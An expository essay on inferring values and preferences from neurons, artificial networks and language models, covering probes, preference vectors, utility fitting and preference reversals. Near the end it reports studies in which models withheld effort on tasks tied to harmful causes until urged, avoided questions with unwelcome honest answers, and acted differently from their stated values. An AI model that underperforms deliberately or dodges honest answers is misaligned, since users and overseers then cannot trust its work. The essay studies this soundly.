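In a 2023 paper, Takuya Isomura and colleagues tried to recover an entire generative model from living neurons. They grew networks of rat neurons on a grid of electrodes and stimulated them with patterns that mixed two hidden sources. With repeated exposure, some neurons came to respond mainly to one source and some to the other. The researchers inferred a generative model from early recordings and used it to predict how the network would later change. Drugs that made the neurons more or less excitable disrupted this specialization, much as changing the model's prior beliefs would.

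Predicting later learning is a much harder test than fitting a model to past activity. But these neurons had nothing to choose between, and the recovered model contained beliefs about the two sources but no prior preference. The result is therefore evidence that researchers can reverse-engineer something like perception, but not that they can do the same for values.

In 2022, Brett Kagan and colleagues connected cultures of human and mouse neurons to a simplified version of the video game Pong. The neurons received a predictable stimulus when the paddle hit the ball and an unpredictable one when it missed. The rallies became longer. Using the free energy principle, the researchers explained this as a tendency to avoid unpredictable input, and they described the cultures as sentient. Other researchers publicly objected to the words "sentience" and "intelligence".

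The dispute was largely about those words, but saying that the cultures preferred predictable input raises a similar problem. Unpredictable stimulation might simply disrupt patterns of activity that led to misses, while patterns that led to hits survived. Play would then improve even if nothing in the dish represented a hit or a miss in advance. Before attributing a preference to the cultures, an observer would want to find such a representation and show that the paddle's movements depended on it.

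### Finding a goal in an artificial network

Researchers can record and alter every number inside an artificial network, so they have all the white-box access they could want. They usually search it in two stages. First they train a *probe*, a simple formula that reads some quantity from the network's internal activity. If *x* is the list of activations, a linear probe estimates the quantity as

*w*·*x* + *b*,

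where training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. Then they intervene. They may *steer* the network by adding a multiple of *w* to its activations, or *patch* it by copying in activations from another run, and see whether its behaviour changes as they predicted.

A probe alone is weak evidence, because a network can carry information that it does not use. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) warns that when a probe can read something about the future from a language model, the model may only be anticipating it, not planning it. Similarly, a perfect scan of Ana's brain might reveal that she will be late for work, even though she does not plan to be. Interventions can also mislead. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) distinguishes changing an agent's action to the intended one from merely changing it, because almost any large enough disturbance will change the action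 somehow. *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (2026) points to studies in which researchers changed a model's behaviour without having correctly identified what normally causes it.

An early success came from a network trained to guide a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese, which was always near the top right corner during training. In 2023 Alexander Turner and colleagues found eleven channels in the network that tracked the cheese's location, and by editing them they could partly redirect the mouse to a place with no cheese. When the cheese was away from the top right corner, the unedited network sometimes guided the mouse to that corner anyway. The network seemed to have more than one goal, depending on the maze, so an observer who tested only whether it sought cheese would have missed its tendency to seek the corner.

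Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried to separate goals from beliefs in GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI. The model had to move to a goal square on grids of up to 15 by 15. A probe recovered a rough map of the grid from activations recorded before the model began to reason. On 11-by-11 grids, a small neural-network probe identified 75.7% of squares correctly, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The researchers found that, on average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map.

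If the decoded maps are accurate, many of the model's failures came from a false belief about where things were, and it was still trying to reach the goal, much as Ana might miss lunch at the café because she had the wrong address. But with only four possible moves, a wrong move will often be right on some slightly different map. Over all moves, the real grid fitted the model's behaviour slightly better than the decoded one (about 87% to 83%). Patching also changed the model's behaviour only when applied to every layer at once, so the experiment does not establish that the model used the decoded map to choose its moves.

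A probe that locates the goal square also detects something closer to a belief than a desire, namely which square the instructions call the goal. Arghal and colleagues got closer to the model's own inclinations by adding a key that it didn't need, since there was no door to open. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs. When two routes were equally short and one had a key on it, the model collected the key in 67% of runs. They suggest that the model had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games. That association could act as a mild preference for keys or as a habit. A simple devaluation test would be to tell the model that it loses points for every key it collects.

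### A preference vector

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for a representation of preference in two models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They repeatedly offered each model a pair of tasks and let it choose which to do. From these choices they calculated a utility for each of 6,000 tasks, then trained a linear probe to predict the utilities from the model's activations. On tasks the probe had not seen, its predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. Gilg and colleagues call the probe's weights a *preference vector*. They reasoned that if this vector represented how good a task seemed to the model, its readings should change when the model's preferences change, and altering it should alter the model's choices.

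The readings did change with the prompt. Adding "you adore cheese" raised the scores of tasks about cheese, and the increases roughly matched the shifts in the model's choices. By default, Gemma's scores for harmful tasks averaged 4.52 lower than for harmless ones, but they averaged 1.15 higher when Gemma was prompted to play an evil character. A comparison probe, trained on a separate model's encoding of the same conversations, still scored the harmful tasks lower, so their wording alone probably does not explain the reversal. But the reversal was clear only in Gemma, and only when the researchers took the reading after the model's reply.

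The researchers steered Gemma by adding the vector to the words of one task and subtracting it from the words of the other. As they went from a strong push against a task to a strong push towards it, the chance that Gemma chose it rose from about 1% to about 99%. A random vector of the same size had no effect. The same methods produced no comparable swing in Qwen, even though the probe predicted Qwen's choices better. As with the learned planners that predicted behaviour well but recovered useless rewards, accurate prediction did not mean that the researchers had found the cause of the choices.

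What the vector represents in Gemma is less clear. The vector also separates true statements from false ones, and the separation reverses when Gemma plays a compulsive liar. Gilg and colleagues take this as a sign that the vector reflects a general sense of good and bad. It could also reflect something like agreement, which might apply both to statements a model treats as true and to tasks it would choose. Gilg and colleagues do not claim that the vector is unique, since several unrelated directions predict the same choices.

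Alternatively, the vector may carry a forecast of what the character will choose. Ana can forecast that she will eat a doughnut and dread it, but forecasts and values are harder to separate in a system that acts by predicting text. In 2023 Jan Kulveit and colleagues described language models as unusual active-inference agents. The models' predictions affected the world because people read and used the text, but the models then had no tight loop for perceiving those effects. When a model's forecast of the next word is also the word it writes, predicting that a character will pick a task and picking it are almost the same event. A model that runs programs and receives the results has a tighter loop, and an observer can more easily ask it to forecast one thing while it pursues another.

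### When an internal variable is a value

David Chalmers proposed in 2025 that researchers should interpret AI systems in terms of attitudes to propositions, such as believing that the café is open or wanting it to be. His ideal is a running log of everything a system believes and wants. Many methods instead find concepts, which don't by themselves show what attitude the system has. If "the café is open" is active in Ana's brain, she may believe it, hope for it or be imagining it. Which attitude she has depends on how the idea affects the rest of her thinking and her actions.

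Suppose an observer has found a variable in Ana's brain that may represent how much she values lunch at the café. The experiments in rats, monkeys and networks suggest how to check whether it does. The table describes what should happen to the variable, or to Ana, if it does.

| What the observer does | If it is a value | If it is something else |
|---|---|---|
| Tells Ana that the café is closed today | It stays the same, though her plan changes | A belief that the café is open weakens |
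| Gives her café food until she is tired of it | It falls before she next visits the café | A habit stays as strong as it was |
| Has her employer book a compulsory lunch there | It stays the same | A forecast that she will eat there rises |
| Raises the variable after the café has moved | She walks to the new address | A habit takes her to the old one |

The rows work best together. A value that Ana learns by counting her past lunches would eventually rise after enough compulsory ones, so the observer has to measure it before then. A prediction of how much she will enjoy the food would also fall once she is tired of it. In that case only the last row would help, by showing whether the variable affects where she goes.

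The monkeys' neurons do well on the test in the second row, and electrical stimulation of the same region can change what a monkey chooses. Gemma's preference vector does well on tests where researchers alter it directly, but it would be useful to also run a test like the compulsory lunch, in which researchers tell the model that a random draw has assigned it a task it normally avoids. If the vector's score for that task rose, the vector would look more like a forecast of what the model will do than a measure of what it prefers.

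In Armstrong's terms, the rows of this table are structural assumptions. They state what people mean by a value, which no recording could have supplied. Most people would probably accept them, and they exclude beliefs, habits and forecasts, but not cravings. Ana's craving for a doughnut persists when she learns that the shop is closed, fades after a big enough breakfast, doesn't grow because her employer has ordered doughnuts for everyone, and would lead her to the shop's new address if it moved. Even if a scan found both the craving and her promise to eat no sugar this month, and measured how strongly each one drives her, someone ordering her lunch would still have to decide which to act on.

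## Whether an agent has one consistent set of values

Ana may have several values that conflict, with no fixed weights for trading one off against another. If her craving and her promise each had a fixed weight, someone ordering her lunch could score every option on both, add up the weighted scores and pick the highest total. Most of the methods so far return a single utility or reward function, so they assume that the agent has already combined its values in some such way.

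### Estimating the weights

Suppose first that the exchange rate is settled, and that Ana cares about two things on her walk home, time and scenery. If *s* is the weight of a point of scenery and *t* the weight of a minute, a route is worth

*s* × scenery − *t* × minutes.

An agent choosing between routes values each point of scenery at *s* and each minute saved at *t*. On Monday she can take a 10-minute route that scores 2 for scenery or a 16-minute route that scores 5. She takes the longer one, so 3*s* is more than 6*t*, and a point of scenery is worth more than two minutes to her. On Tuesday the scenic route takes 22 minutes and scores 6. This time she takes the 10-minute route, so 4*s* is less than 12*t*, and a point is worth less than three minutes. More choices would narrow the range for the ratio of *s* to *t*, but they would never reveal either weight separately, because doubling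 both leaves every comparison unchanged. If her choices are noisy, doubling the weights makes them more regular, but so does halving the noise, so the observer still can't tell how large the weights are.

If each extra point of scenery always adds exactly two minutes to a route, the observer cannot work out even the ratio of *s* to *t*. A route with *k* more points is better by *k*(*s* − 2*t*), so if Ana always takes the prettier route, the observer learns only that *s* is more than 2*t*. She may value a point at slightly over two minutes, or she may not care about time at all. Roadworks would help the observer tell these apart. If they add five minutes to a route that is three points prettier, she will still take it only if 3*s* is more than 11*t*.

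*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) estimates such weights in two stages. People first compare examples to establish what each value means in a particular setting, such as how much more sustainable one drive is than another. Inverse reinforcement learning then finds the weights that best reproduce an agent's behaviour. In the paper's example, a route through the city centre scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, while a highway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability prefers the highway, although it is less efficient, because its weighted total is −5.4 and the city route's is −5.6. An observer who assumed that drivers follow only their most important value would wrongly conclude that this driver values sustainability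 more.

The method was tested on two simulations. In one, firefighters weigh professionalism against "proximity", meaning saving lives even at great risk, and the method recovered six pairs of weights to within about 0.002. In the other, drivers cross part of Shanghai's road network, weighing sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The method reproduced the drivers' routes but not always their weights. For one driver, whose true weights were 0 for sustainability and 0.67 for efficiency, it returned 0.15 and 0.45. Roads that save fuel also tend to save time, so the method could not tell from the routes how much weight the driver gave to each value. The learned weights still ranked 95% of random pairs of routes as this driver would.

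These agents were easy cases, because the researchers had built them to follow a weighted sum and gave the method their exact policies instead of a sample of their behaviour. The tests show that the method can find an agent's weights when those weights are fixed. An agent with fixed weights has a single ranking of its options, however many values it weighs. A single utility function fails to describe an agent only if its weights change with how a choice arises.

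### Prices and choices

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that people's rankings do change in this way. They used pairs of bets like these:

| | Chance of winning | Win | Otherwise lose | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% | $4 | $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% | $16 | $2 | $3.94 |

Subjects chose one bet from each pair, and later gave the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of 173 subjects, 127 (73%) asked a higher price for the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. Random error would produce reversals in both directions, but subjects rarely chose the long shot and then asked a higher price for the safe bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that people naming a price start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it down enough, which gives the prize more weight in pricing than in choosing.

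This *preference reversal* can be expensive. Suppose Ana chooses the safe bet over the long shot, but would buy or sell the safe bet for $4 and the long shot for $7. A trader buys her safe bet for $4, sells her the long shot for $7, and then lets her swap the long shot for the safe bet. She now has the bet she started with and $3 less. When Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu put people through trades of this kind in 1990, most soon stopped reversing. They may have either discovered what they had preferred all along or settled on a consistent ranking to stop losing money.

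The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the finding in 1979 by paying people according to their answers, but the reversals persisted. In 1990 Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman traced about two thirds of the reversals to people overpricing the long shot, and only about a tenth to preferences that were circular. An observer might therefore treat the prices as distorted and the choices as closer to what people want.

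### A rational agent inside the person

Much of behavioural welfare economics, which studies how to judge people's interests when their choices conflict, generalises this idea. Economists who take this approach assume that a person has consistent preferences that errors distort, and they try to remove the errors.

Suppose a patient is indifferent between keeping a bad knee and having an operation with a 90% chance of full health and a 10% chance of death. If full health is worth 1 and death 0, life with the bad knee is worth 0.9 under expected utility theory. But experiments suggest that people typically treat a 90% chance as if it were about 71%. In 2001 Han Bleichrodt, Jose Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker proposed correcting for this distortion and for the way people treat losses. The first correction alone lowers the value of life with the bad knee to about 0.71, which makes surgery look more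 attractive than the patient's answer implied.

In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden object that this programme treats a human being as a rational agent inside an error-prone psychological shell. They ask what would happen if a person had unlimited powers of reasoning but otherwise the same psychology. Suppose Ana takes cake in a cafeteria when the cake is at the front, and fruit when the fruit is. Better reasoning need not change her choices, because seeing cake first may just make her want it more, which involves no false belief or error in logic. An economist who calls one of her choices a mistake assumes that she has an inner rational agent whose preferences don't depend on the order of the food, and psychology provides no evidence of such an agent.

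Infante and colleagues go a step beyond Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because they doubt that there is always a set of true preferences beneath a person's errors. Their objection still allows some corrections. If Ana skips the café because she wrongly thinks it is closed, an observer can identify the false belief and work out what she would do without it. In the example of the cake and the fruit, nobody can identify a comparable error.

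In 2009, Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed an alternative that does not rely on inner preferences. They describe each choice by the available options and the conditions under which it is made, such as the order of the options or the time of day. An option *x* is *unambiguously chosen over* another option *y* if the person never chooses *y* when *x* is available, whatever the conditions. Suppose Ana always picks the café over the doughnut when she chooses at home, but the doughnut over the café when she chooses at the shop door. Their rule leaves these two lunches unranked, but if she never skips lunch when she could eat at the café, it still ranks the café above going hungry. The resulting ranking cannot contain a cycle, because a person offered all the options in the cycle could not choose any of them.

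This is more cautious than guessing which choices reflect Ana's real values, but it gives a helper the least guidance when her choices conflict, which is when the helper needs it most. Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow an observer to discard choices that a person made under a misunderstanding, using evidence from psychology or neuroscience. Discarding Ana's choices at the shop door would rank the café first, while discarding her choices at home would rank the doughnut first. Unless one set of choices involves a plain factual error, the observer is again guessing which set reflects her real values.

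### A mind of many predictors

Conflicting choices make more sense if a person contains several agents. In his 2018 essay *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment*, Jan Kulveit combines this old idea with active inference. In his model, evolution has built many subsystems into the brain's layers of prediction. Each one tracks some variable, "predicts" its desirable state and signals an error when the actual state falls short. One subsystem may track hunger, and a far more elaborate one may track social status. The subsystems compete, bargain and sometimes model one another, and these interactions determine what the person does.

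Perfectly consistent subsystems can produce an inconsistent person. Suppose three of them settle Ana's lunch by majority vote.

| Subsystem | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appetite | Doughnut | Café | Sandwich at her desk |
| Health | Café | Sandwich at her desk | Doughnut |
| Thrift | Sandwich at her desk | Doughnut | Café |

Appetite and thrift rank the doughnut above the café, appetite and health rank the café above the sandwich, and health and thrift rank the sandwich above the doughnut. Ana's choices therefore form a cycle, so no utility function fits them. If the subsystems instead maximised a weighted sum of their utilities, she would have a single ranking. Kulveit allows for this but warns that the compromise may not last.

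He expects people to be most consistent in narrow domains, where one subsystem controls behaviour, and least consistent when they trade money against free time or friendship. That seems plausible, but preference reversals are some evidence against it, since they occur with simple bets for money.

The model also implies that a machine learning values by choosing its own questions can steer the answers, because a well-chosen question can give one subsystem more influence than another. If its questions engage only the part of the mind that explains and justifies, the machine may learn mostly what society approves of.

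Kulveit also thinks that beliefs and motivations are hard to separate in such a mind. Someone whose internal model strongly predicts failure and suffering may act in ways that bring the failure about, because that reduces the prediction error. For example, a man who is sure he will fail an interview might stay up late and arrive unprepared. An observer who inferred his values from his actions would conclude that he did not want the job, and a helper who believed this might cancel his next interview.

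Abram Demski agreed that inferring values is hard, but replied that predictive processing adds no new reason for it. A predictive-processing agent need not do only what it has learned to expect. Some versions of active inference reproduce expected-utility planning exactly and others do not, so the example of the failing man follows from one version of the theory, not from the general idea. Demski also pointed out that beliefs and utilities can already trade off against each other in standard decision theory. He even considered it good news if a mind is made of several agents, each with its own utility function, because a helper would then need only a fair way to divide benefits among them.

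In response, Kulveit gave a confidence of 0.6 that active inference is a basic mechanism and 0.95 for the narrower claim that perception works by prediction. His boldest prediction was that people will sometimes harm themselves to prove their own models right. Demski suspected a social cause, since being seen to be right is useful, and suggested testing animals that do not live in groups. In the test, an animal pushes an object towards a target while false feedback misleads it about the object's position, and then the feedback becomes accurate. An animal that wants its expectations to come true should first push the object to where it had believed the object was. But Demski noted that the animal might also go back because it trusts a familiar route.

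### Fitting a utility function to a language model

Researchers can ask a language model thousands of questions in an afternoon, so they have tested models for a single ranking far more thoroughly than anyone has tested a person. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had 23 models choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, from receiving a kayak to a fall in global poverty. They assumed that the utility of each outcome varies around an average *μ* with variance *σ*². The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then

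Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, for instance, the model picks the better outcome 84% of the time.

The larger the model, the better such utilities predicted its choices. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of random triples of outcomes formed a cycle. When asked free-form questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Some of the rankings were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it may deny this preference when asked directly.

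Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that this ranking came from forcing the model to choose. They asked GPT-4o to compare the same countries on a four-point scale with no neutral option and on a five-point scale with one. The model again produced a ranking on the four-point scale, but on the five-point scale it answered "no preference" for every pair.

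Mazeika and colleagues had checked that a model's utilities stayed similar when the wording changed, though they did not report this check for the ranking of countries. Utilities fitted to GPT-4o's answers in seven languages, with typing errors, or with options called "Red" and "Blue" instead of "A" and "B" were strongly correlated. But the model always had to pick one of two outcomes, whereas Khan and colleagues changed what kind of answer it could give. The two results are compatible, because GPT-4o may have both a consistent leaning that determines its answer when it has to choose and a trained habit of treating lives as equal when it doesn't. Which of these matters depends on the use. The leaning matters in a system that allocates scarce medicine, for example, because the system cannot always answer "no preference".

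When forced to choose between two outcomes, a model sometimes picks "A" regardless of which outcome has that label. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as an expression of indifference, and found that counting such cases as 50:50 made the utilities fit much better. The better fit supports counting them this way, but a model that had not compared the outcomes at all could show the same habit.

### When an option gets better

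A utility function that fits a fixed list of outcomes may fail when the outcomes change. If Ana prefers the café lunch to a doughnut, she should still prefer it after the soup improves. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, built 100 "ladders" to test this principle. Each ladder takes an outcome from Mazeika and colleagues' list and varies its most important feature over seven rungs, from least to most desirable. Models compared every rung with 30 unrelated outcomes. Each series of comparisons between a ladder and one unrelated outcome passed if the model never became less likely to choose the ladder's outcome as it improved.

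On average, 59.5% of the series passed. When models compared two rungs directly, they picked the better one about 97% of the time, so the failures did not come from confusion about the ladders. The models did worst on religion and personal freedom, where people also disagree, and best on protecting life and species.

The test is strict, since a single dip from 50% to 48% makes a series fail. Overall, however, choices did mostly rise with the rungs. The test also passes a model that picks the ladder's outcome every time, however poor the rung. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80%, but its average curves were notably flat, so some of its success may reflect indifference to the improvements.

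Ajayi and colleagues found no sign that bigger models are more coherent. GPT-5.4 passed their coherence test 41% of the time, and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini passed 54% of the time. Letting the models reason first raised these figures to 59% and 74%, though it lowered the score of another model, GLM-4.5. Mazeika and colleagues found that coherence grows with scale, but they counted preference cycles among fixed outcomes, an easier test to pass.

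### From answers to actions

Most of these choices have no consequences for the models. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. When offered a shorter or longer version of the same task, the models chose the shorter one more often for tedious work, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative work, such as inventing metaphors. They avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. Almost all of them preferred questions designed to elicit the kind of text they write when left to themselves. More capable models had stronger preferences and fewer cycles, as in Mazeika and colleagues' study.

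Having to do the work makes these choices more informative than a survey, though it is less clear that the work burdens the model as an hour of sorting would burden Ana. Either way, the actions language models choose often seem to differ from the values they state. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Hua Shen, Nicholas Clark and Tanushree Mitra that found a substantial gap between the two. They also cite other work in which models agreed closely with one another about values but often acted differently from their own reports.

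A model's preferences might also affect how hard it works. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and the utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of further choices. They then gave the models writing tasks and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Judges who did not know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for a high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the models were urged to try hard, judges preferred the resulting text 76.8% of the time, so the models were able to do better. The models also wrote worse when the sponsor's cause was harmful, which shows that they took the cause into account in those cases.

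So a model's ranking of outcomes may have no effect on its effort, but the ranking could still reflect a real preference. Someone might prefer that a prize go to a hospital rather than a museum and write an equally good essay for either. In the experiments in *Value Leakage* (2026), however, how long models persisted at a task that led to a donation depended on who would receive it.

If a model's judgements about someone else's preferences are inconsistent, an assistant that estimates that person's utility from them could reach different conclusions depending on which questions it asks. Suppose the assistant judges that Ana would pay €25 for a lamp and €10 for a mug. It should also judge that she would pay €15 to exchange the mug for the lamp. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' judgements satisfy relations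 of this kind and concluded that no single utility function can faithfully summarise them.

### What would count as stability

A stable preference should survive changes that don't affect the options, respond in the right direction to changes that do, and carry over to situations in which the agent acts on it. How stable an agent's preferences appear can depend on which change is tested. GPT-4o's utilities for a range of outcomes stayed much the same when researchers translated the questions into Arabic, but its ranking of countries disappeared when it could give a neutral answer.

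The observer has to decide which changes to a question make no difference. Most people would say that swapping the letters "A" and "B" makes none. Adding a neutral answer is harder to classify because it gives the agent something new to choose, much as a second apple in the basket changes what a polite guest can take. Bernheim and Rangel's approach suggests that a cautious observer should rely only on rankings that hold in every reasonable format, for models as well as people. GPT-4o's ranking of countries would not qualify, but most models' preference for the higher of two rungs on the same ladder probably would.

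It also helps to know that a method can find a stable preference when there is one. Buchanan and Foster trained an open model to have a chosen degree of risk aversion, then accurately recovered that degree from the model's choices on menus that were not in its training data. If the same method finds erratic preferences in another model, the method is less likely to be the cause.

An agent can have stable preferences without having a single ranking of its options. If Ana always chooses the café over the doughnut in the morning at home, but the doughnut over the café at noon at the shop door, an observer can predict both choices and say how her preference depends on where she is. A friend who has to order her lunch in advance still has to decide which ranking to follow.
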